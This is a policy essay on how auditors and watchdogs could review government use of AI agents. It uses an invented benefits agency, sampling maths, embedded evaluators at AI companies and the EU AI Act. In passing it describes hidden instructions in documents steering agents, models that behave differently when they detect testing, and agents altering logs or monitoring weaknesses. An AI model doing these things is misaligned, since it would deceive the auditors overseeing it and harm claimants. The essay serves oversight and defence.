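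An agency's easiest response to a finding is probably to agree and then do nothing. There is no dispute for journalists to report, and the officials who made the promise may have left by the time anyone checks. A reviewer can make this harder by requiring proof and publishing missed deadlines, as GAO does, but this works only if someone with power over the agency cares.

The Swedish data protection case doesn't fit any of the four, because the agency withdrew its model before the authority had made a finding.

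### When a weak review is worse than none

A review can do harm by reassuring people about something the reviewer never established, as the ombudsman's 2017 Robodebt report did about the scheme's legality. A sentence saying that the ombudsman had not settled that question would have made the report much less useful to the government. The royal commission concluded that the investigation did more harm than good, but this can't be certain, because without it ministers might have relied on the department's own legal advice.

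A review based on thin evidence can still be useful if its claims are modest. The first warning about chat tools in American veterans' hospitals had little evidence behind it, but its claims went no further than that evidence supported, and the Department of Veterans Affairs made a change in response.

The danger is greatest when an agency can present a narrow check as approval of the whole system. A ministry could cite a pass in the Dutch audit of nine algorithms as proof that its system makes accurate decisions. Europol could similarly use its fundamental rights officer's approval of face recognition software, although there is no public evidence that it has.

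### What twelve cases cannot settle

The comparison has too few cases to distinguish between the many possible explanations. Some of the cases are also closely related, since two concern the same Swedish model and two concern the same European supervisor. Several pressures usually acted at once, as they did before the Swedish agency withdrew its model, and a comparison of this kind cannot show what would have happened without any one of them.

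Consequences for an agency are also easier to notice once the outcome is known, so hindsight may be why they rank first. A fairer test would estimate, before the agency responds, what it would lose by complying and by refusing. All the reviewers work in wealthy democracies with a fairly free press, so publicity and lawsuits may have less effect elsewhere.

The cases are also not a random sample, because most are known through a scandal, a court case or a journalist's request for documents. An agency that quietly repairs a model after an auditor's phone call is unlikely to be reported publicly, and neither is one that persuades a reviewer to drop a justified complaint. The absence of such cases could make review look either less or more effective than it is.

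GAO's 35 recommendations come closest to avoiding this problem because GAO reports on all of them, including the routine ones. Many concerned lists and plans, so their low rate of implementation may not apply to a discovery as serious as OXREC's swapped formulas. But it does suggest that reviewers' advice is followed less often than the famous cases imply.

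## Whether peer-agency review could work for advanced AI

The Dutch inspectors could check OXREC thoroughly because it had only thirteen questions and a published formula. Public bodies are now adopting general-purpose models, which can respond to almost any request in ordinary language. They can also use these models to build agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as reading a file, searching a database and sending a letter. The European Data Protection Supervisor mapped AI in the EU's institutions and found growing use of generative AI and more reliance on off-the-shelf tools (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

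### From a formula to an agent

An agency that buys a general-purpose model usually uses it over the internet, while the supplier keeps the only copy. Reviewers who visit the agency can examine its instructions to the model, its logs and its contract, but not the model itself. Even a copy would be less useful than OXREC's code was, because a large model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can compare with a published formula, so reviewers have to judge it mainly by what it does.

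Suppliers of advanced AI also replace their models often. OXREC's formulas stayed swapped for seven years, so the inspectors had plenty of time to find the mistake. Their investigation took ten months, and a review of an advanced model that took as long could end with findings about a version the agency no longer uses.

A risk-scoring model produces one number per person, while an agent may take dozens of steps on a single case. The agent could misread a payslip, look up the wrong person, or follow an instruction someone has hidden in a document. The inspectors listed every possible input to OXREC in advance, which nobody can do for an agent.

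A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason outsiders shouldn't rely on testing a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that serious harm can occur while a company is still using a model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but its last point clearly applies to public bodies. If two agencies used the same model but only one let it stop payments, the model's mistakes could leave people without money only at that agency.

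AI agents are easier to review than human officials in some ways. A reviewer can give an agent the same claim a thousand times, changing only the name, which would be impossible with an official. Agents can also record every step they take, if the agency turns on logging and keeps the results.

### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency receives two million claims a year and lets AI agents decide most of them. The agents run on a company's general-purpose model. They read each claim, ask for missing documents, check government records, grant or refuse the benefit and write to the claimant. The reviewer is a national audit office with a right of access to the agency's systems.

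#### Before launch

A lawyer at the audit office first compares the agents' instructions and permissions with the statute. In Australia, this comparison would have shown that the welfare software did not allow for the second decision Parliament had introduced.

Testers then give the agents old claims that experienced officials have decided again from scratch. They submit pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's country of birth, and documents containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim. They also pose as managers, order the agents to reject every tenth claim to save money, and record whether the agents obey.

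The agents next work on real claims alongside officials for two months, because the model may recognise artificial ones. Only the officials' decisions count. The trial also shows how often the officials are wrong. If the officials make more mistakes than the agents, not using the agents would hurt claimants.

The contract should also oblige the supplier to announce new versions, keep old ones available for tests and let the audit office run those tests itself. The agency will have much less bargaining power once its staff depend on the product.

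#### During use

After launch, the audit office picks decided claims at random and checks each one thoroughly. If the agents get a share *p* of claims wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When a sample contains no mistakes, the auditors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless claims needed | Wrong decisions a year at that rate |
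|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 20,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 200 |

A reviewer can estimate how many claims to check by dividing three by the failure rate, which gives 600 claims for 0.5% and 3,000 for 0.1%. These numbers would be almost the same for an agency with twenty million claims. If each check takes half an hour, 600 claims would take two people a month, and 3,000 would take one person most of a year.

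The result gives only limited assurance. A failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 2,000 wrong decisions a year, about twice the number of people who unlawfully lost their payments under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework. If the auditors find one mistake in the sample, they need about 950 claims instead of about 600 to rule out a failure rate of 0.5%. To rule out that rate separately for immigrants and natives, they need about 600 faultless cases from each group. When the supplier changes the model, the old sample provides little evidence about the new version.

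Random checks still work well against ordinary faults. Suppose an update in March makes the agents reject every claim with a handwritten doctor's certificate, and 0.3% of claims have one. That affects about 500 people a month. A monthly sample of 600 claims has an 84% chance of including at least one of theirs, and over two months the chance rises to 97%.

#### What a random sample misses

Suppose a senior official secretly tells the agents to find reasons to refuse 200 people who have criticised the government. They make up 0.01% of the year's claims. A random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including any of them, and a single refusal would probably look like an ordinary mistake. The official could make detection even harder by choosing critics whose files already contain a minor irregularity.

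The audit office could instead rerun all two million claims through a clean copy of the agents, with the names removed, and compare the results with the originals. But models don't always give the same answer twice. If 1% of decisions changed by chance, the auditors would have to search 20,000 differences for 200 victims. Examining every change to the agents' instructions and finding out who made it would take less work, because there should be far fewer changes than claims.

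This depends on logs that the official can't alter. An agent with broad access to the agency's computers might alter them too, so the logs should go straight to a store that neither the managers nor the agents control. Monitoring systems also have weaknesses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A benefits agency is unlikely to have better defences than a leading AI company.

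Sampling also fails when the rule is unlawful but both the agency and the auditors believe it is lawful. The auditors could check 3,000 Australian cancellations, find that the software followed its instructions every time, and miss that each cancellation broke the law.

#### After an incident

When the auditors notice the rejected certificates, they have to find out when the fault began, what caused it and whom it affected. They compare the date of the first wrong refusal with the dates of updates to the model and changes to the agents' instructions. They run the same claims through the old and new versions. If only the new version rejects them, the update is the likely cause, and the agency can search for every claim since March that included a handwritten certificate and decide it again.

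Auditors need the original documents, instructions and records of each step. Asking the agents to explain their decisions is a poor substitute, because a model can give a plausible reason for a decision without having access to what actually caused it. The auditors also need the version of the model that the agency used. If the supplier has withdrawn it, they may never be able to separate the model's faults from the agency's.

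The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would be enough for this invented incident, but the Australian cancellations went on for more than two years before the department paused them. An agency that kept its logs for only six months might not be able to identify the first victims.

### A technical institute that tests for other watchdogs

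Few ombudsmen or auditors employ people who can do this work, and AI companies can pay those people much more. A country could put its experts in one institute that tests systems for all its watchdogs. The ombudsman would contribute the legal powers and the complaints.

Britain and the United States already have institutes with some of the skills peer review would need. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both were set up mainly to study companies' models, including whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, not to check how a ministry treats claimants.

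A test of the model alone could mislead a watchdog, much as laboratory tests poorly predicted how well face recognition would work on Europol's pictures. An institute could find a model accurate in general even though the benefits agency's instructions make it unreliable on handwritten certificates. Testing the agency's whole system on its own cases would address this, but it takes longer and requires the agency's data.

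The institutes also depend on companies for early access to models. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee from the head of Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, describes the company's work with the British institute as part of a valued partnership with the government. A partnership gives testers access without a legal fight, but an institute that embarrasses a company or its government customer may find the next model harder to obtain.

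Relying on one institute would also put much of the country's technical capacity under one minister. If that minister wanted a benefits system to succeed, this could bias the findings given to every watchdog that relied on the institute. It would help to give the institute a protected budget and a head whom ministers can't dismiss, and to let watchdogs hire a university when they distrust the institute's results.

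### Evaluators inside the organisation

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators are private bodies, so they are not peer reviewers, but their experience shows what someone working on site with a company laptop can find out about advanced AI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the evidence about its models is too sensitive to publish, so the company shows it to evaluators who can report reasoned conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for setting the scope of the work, resolving disputes and publishing results.

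The terms differ considerably. The terms for Anthropic come from a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). For OpenAI, the table gives Apollo's terms as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them and as Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

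| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Offices, laptops and tools much like those of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Company encourages staff to share information | Substantive talks with staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance require telling it first |
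| Company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require redactions in set categories | It may request redactions of confidential information |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions affect their conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

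#### What inside access revealed

METR's first long assessment at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

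Their access to the private version of a company report showed how it differed from the public one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company was less sure and said a factor above two was plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording was therefore arguably accurate, but it left out the uncertainty, and a reviewer who sees only the finished text can't detect such an omission.

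METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment began before the October announcement, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, not just the set categories in the table. Anthropic said the redactions covered material that could help other AI developers.

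A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. White refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair replied the same day, distinguishing publishing the report from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a private copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). His argument is strong because a committee that kept the report confidential would not give Anthropic's research to its competitors, though each extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

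#### Objections to embedding

Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI's arrangement fell short of its chief executive's September promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme breaks the promise but welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

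Each project is also narrow in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. This work is useful, but it wouldn't show what OpenAI does when a test gives a bad result.

Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't address the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access.

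Funding raises a similar question. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, because their authority comes from the law. A public reviewer inside a benefits agency would need the same protection. American inspectors general come close to this model, though the president can dismiss them.

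A short review covering many agencies might avoid some of these difficulties. In early 2026, METR reviewed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and was given access to their most capable models. It presented the results together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An auditor could review ten ministries in the same way. No ministry could then complain of being singled out, and any that refused access would stand out.

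### Approval before use

A government could also bar agencies from starting to use high-risk AI agents until an outside body agrees. Europol's prior consultations showed the advantage of reviewing a system before an agency depends on it.

Frequent updates are the main difficulty. If every new version needs approval, the agency may be stuck with an old model that has known security faults, but if no update needs it, the approval soon covers a system that no longer exists. The approving body could set limits that apply to every version. For example, it might let the AI agents grant benefits but require an official to decide every refusal, and demand that the standard tests be rerun after each update. The agency would then lose some of its savings, and officials might start accepting the agents' proposed refusals without reading them.

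An agency facing complaints about an AI system can also defend itself by pointing out that the reviewer approved it, and the reviewer may be reluctant to admit its own mistake. A different office should therefore investigate incidents.

Agencies may start using AI without approval, as the US Agriculture Department did for most of its AI uses. A technical barrier would be more reliable. In the invented agency, the payment system could reject decisions from any agent that lacked a valid approval code, so managers would notice a missing approval on the first day. Someone who controls the payment system could still remove the barrier, but that would leave a record and be harder to excuse as an oversight.

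### How the EU AI Act covers public bodies

The EU AI Act treats systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, along with many used in policing, migration and the courts. Each country must choose a body to supervise AI systems, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority. This authority can demand documents, order corrections and have a system withdrawn. It can also ask for the source code if documents and tests aren't enough. The authority for policing, migration and justice must be the data protection authority or an equally independent body. Countries have more choice for benefits, though the authority must still act independently.

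Bijlsma and colleagues note that a Dutch draft law makes the data protection authority responsible for supervising high-risk uses of AI. That authority fined the tax administration, and its chair has already named OXREC as an example of an AI system. The Justice and Security Inspectorate, which investigated OXREC, may therefore have to share oversight with a body that has stronger powers.

The Act also offers a version of the technical institute. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality office, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests when a system's documents don't show whether the law was broken. This could help an office without technical staff if the authority has testers available.

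But the Act doesn't require an outside body to approve a benefits system before use. The provider assesses whether the system meets the requirements, and the agency assesses its effects on people's rights. For the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is both the market surveillance authority and a notified body, which certifies certain systems before use. In the EDPS's annual report, Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski promises a "functional separation" between these new tasks and data protection. The greater conflict may be between the two AI roles, since the office might have to investigate a system it had certified.

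#### The national security exemption

The Act does not apply to AI that an organisation uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work. An intelligence service's search tool is therefore exempt, but the Act covers the same tool when the police use it to investigate burglaries. The word "exclusively" matters because governments can describe border control or the surveillance of protesters as national security, and a reviewer may lack the clearance to check that description. The Dutch reviewers of the intelligence services fill part of this gap under a separate law, but the Act doesn't require other countries to have similar reviewers.

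#### Fines and dates

Fines on national public bodies will vary by country, as they do under data protection law, because the Act lets each member state decide how far they apply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). EU institutions are not exempt, and the Supervisor may fine them up to €1.5 million for prohibited uses of AI and €750,000 for other breaches (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 100*). Both limits are well below the €3.7 million the Dutch tax administration was fined for its blacklist. The fines also must not interfere with the institution's effective operation, so legislators took seriously the argument about punishing the public twice.

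The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI (July 30 2026)* (2026) marks its changes in the text of the Act. The main dates, from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and a Slovenian regulator's page, AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, are now:

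| Date | What must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New systems for listed high-risk uses, such as benefits and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026. An agency that introduces its agents in November 2027 could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply, unless someone substantially modifies the system after the December date. For agents, much depends on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a substantial modification. The Act's definition excludes changes the provider planned for in its original assessment, so a provider could try to avoid the earlier deadline by describing future updates in advance.

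Even after 2030, supervision will be split between the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, and the national authority, which supervises the benefits agency. If the model caused the fault with the handwritten certificates, the national authority might need the AI Office's help to get information about the model.

### Proposals for governments' own AI

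Australia's royal commission suggested creating a body to audit automated government decisions, but Parliament has not created one. Many of the AI safety proposals of 2026 concern companies rather than government agencies. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law based on these principles could make the models safer without giving an ombudsman any right to see how a ministry uses them.

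Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a more direct proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse illegal actions even when the people in charge order them. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders or tell a journalist about them, and a government that replaces those officials with obedient AI agents loses that protection. A reviewer could test for refusals before launch, as in the invented agency.

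The difficulty is deciding what is illegal. An agent that relied on the Australian department's mistaken legal advice of January 2017 would have gone ahead with Robodebt. If it had relied on its own reading of the law, it might have refused, but such an agent might also block lawful payments when its reading was wrong. Refusals are therefore most useful against obvious abuses, such as an order to punish the government's critics.

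#### Cost and delay

For an agency with two million claims, hiring two people to check 600 a month is a small expense. But Dutch central government alone reported 120 AI systems in practical use in 2024, and giving each the same attention would take 240 people. Reviewers would have to reserve these checks for systems that can take away someone's money or liberty. They could use AI to read the remaining logs, though a model from the same supplier as the agency's agents might miss the mistakes those agents make.

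Delay also harms claimants, who may wait longer for an official than for an agent. Once a set of test claims exists, a computer can quickly repeat the tests after an update. Legal analysis is slower, but reviewers need to repeat it only when the law or the agents' instructions or permissions change.

#### Secrecy and shared political control

Agencies will object that disclosing the AI agents' instructions would help people cheat, as Sweden's benefits agency argued about its risk scores. That is a reason to keep some instructions from the public, but not from an auditor. The supplier's trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a reviewer with power over public bodies may have none over a company. The simplest solution is for the government to make the reviewer's access a condition of the purchase. It may have to give up a better model if the supplier refuses.

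Peer-agency review doesn't work if one political leadership controls both the agency and everyone who checks it. Political pressure can be as mild as a delay in deciding who will hold the reviewer's post. Wiewiórowski's five-year term as European Data Protection Supervisor ran out in December 2024, and the selection for the next term was still going on in 2025. The Parliament and the Council, which fill the post, had already overridden his order to Europol. There is no evidence that the delay changed any of his decisions, but a supervisor waiting to learn whether he will keep his job has a reason to avoid annoying the institutions that decide.

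Keeping evidence in more than one place, as happened in Sweden, would make abuse harder. The invented agency could send its agents' logs to parliament's auditor every day. The auditor would then hold sensitive information about millions of people, which would create a new risk of leaks.

The auditor could intrude less by keeping only a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could later ask for the logs, recalculate the code and check whether it matches. The fingerprint can't show that the logs were complete when the agency made them, so the auditor would also need to make unannounced visits and compare the logs with the letters claimants received.
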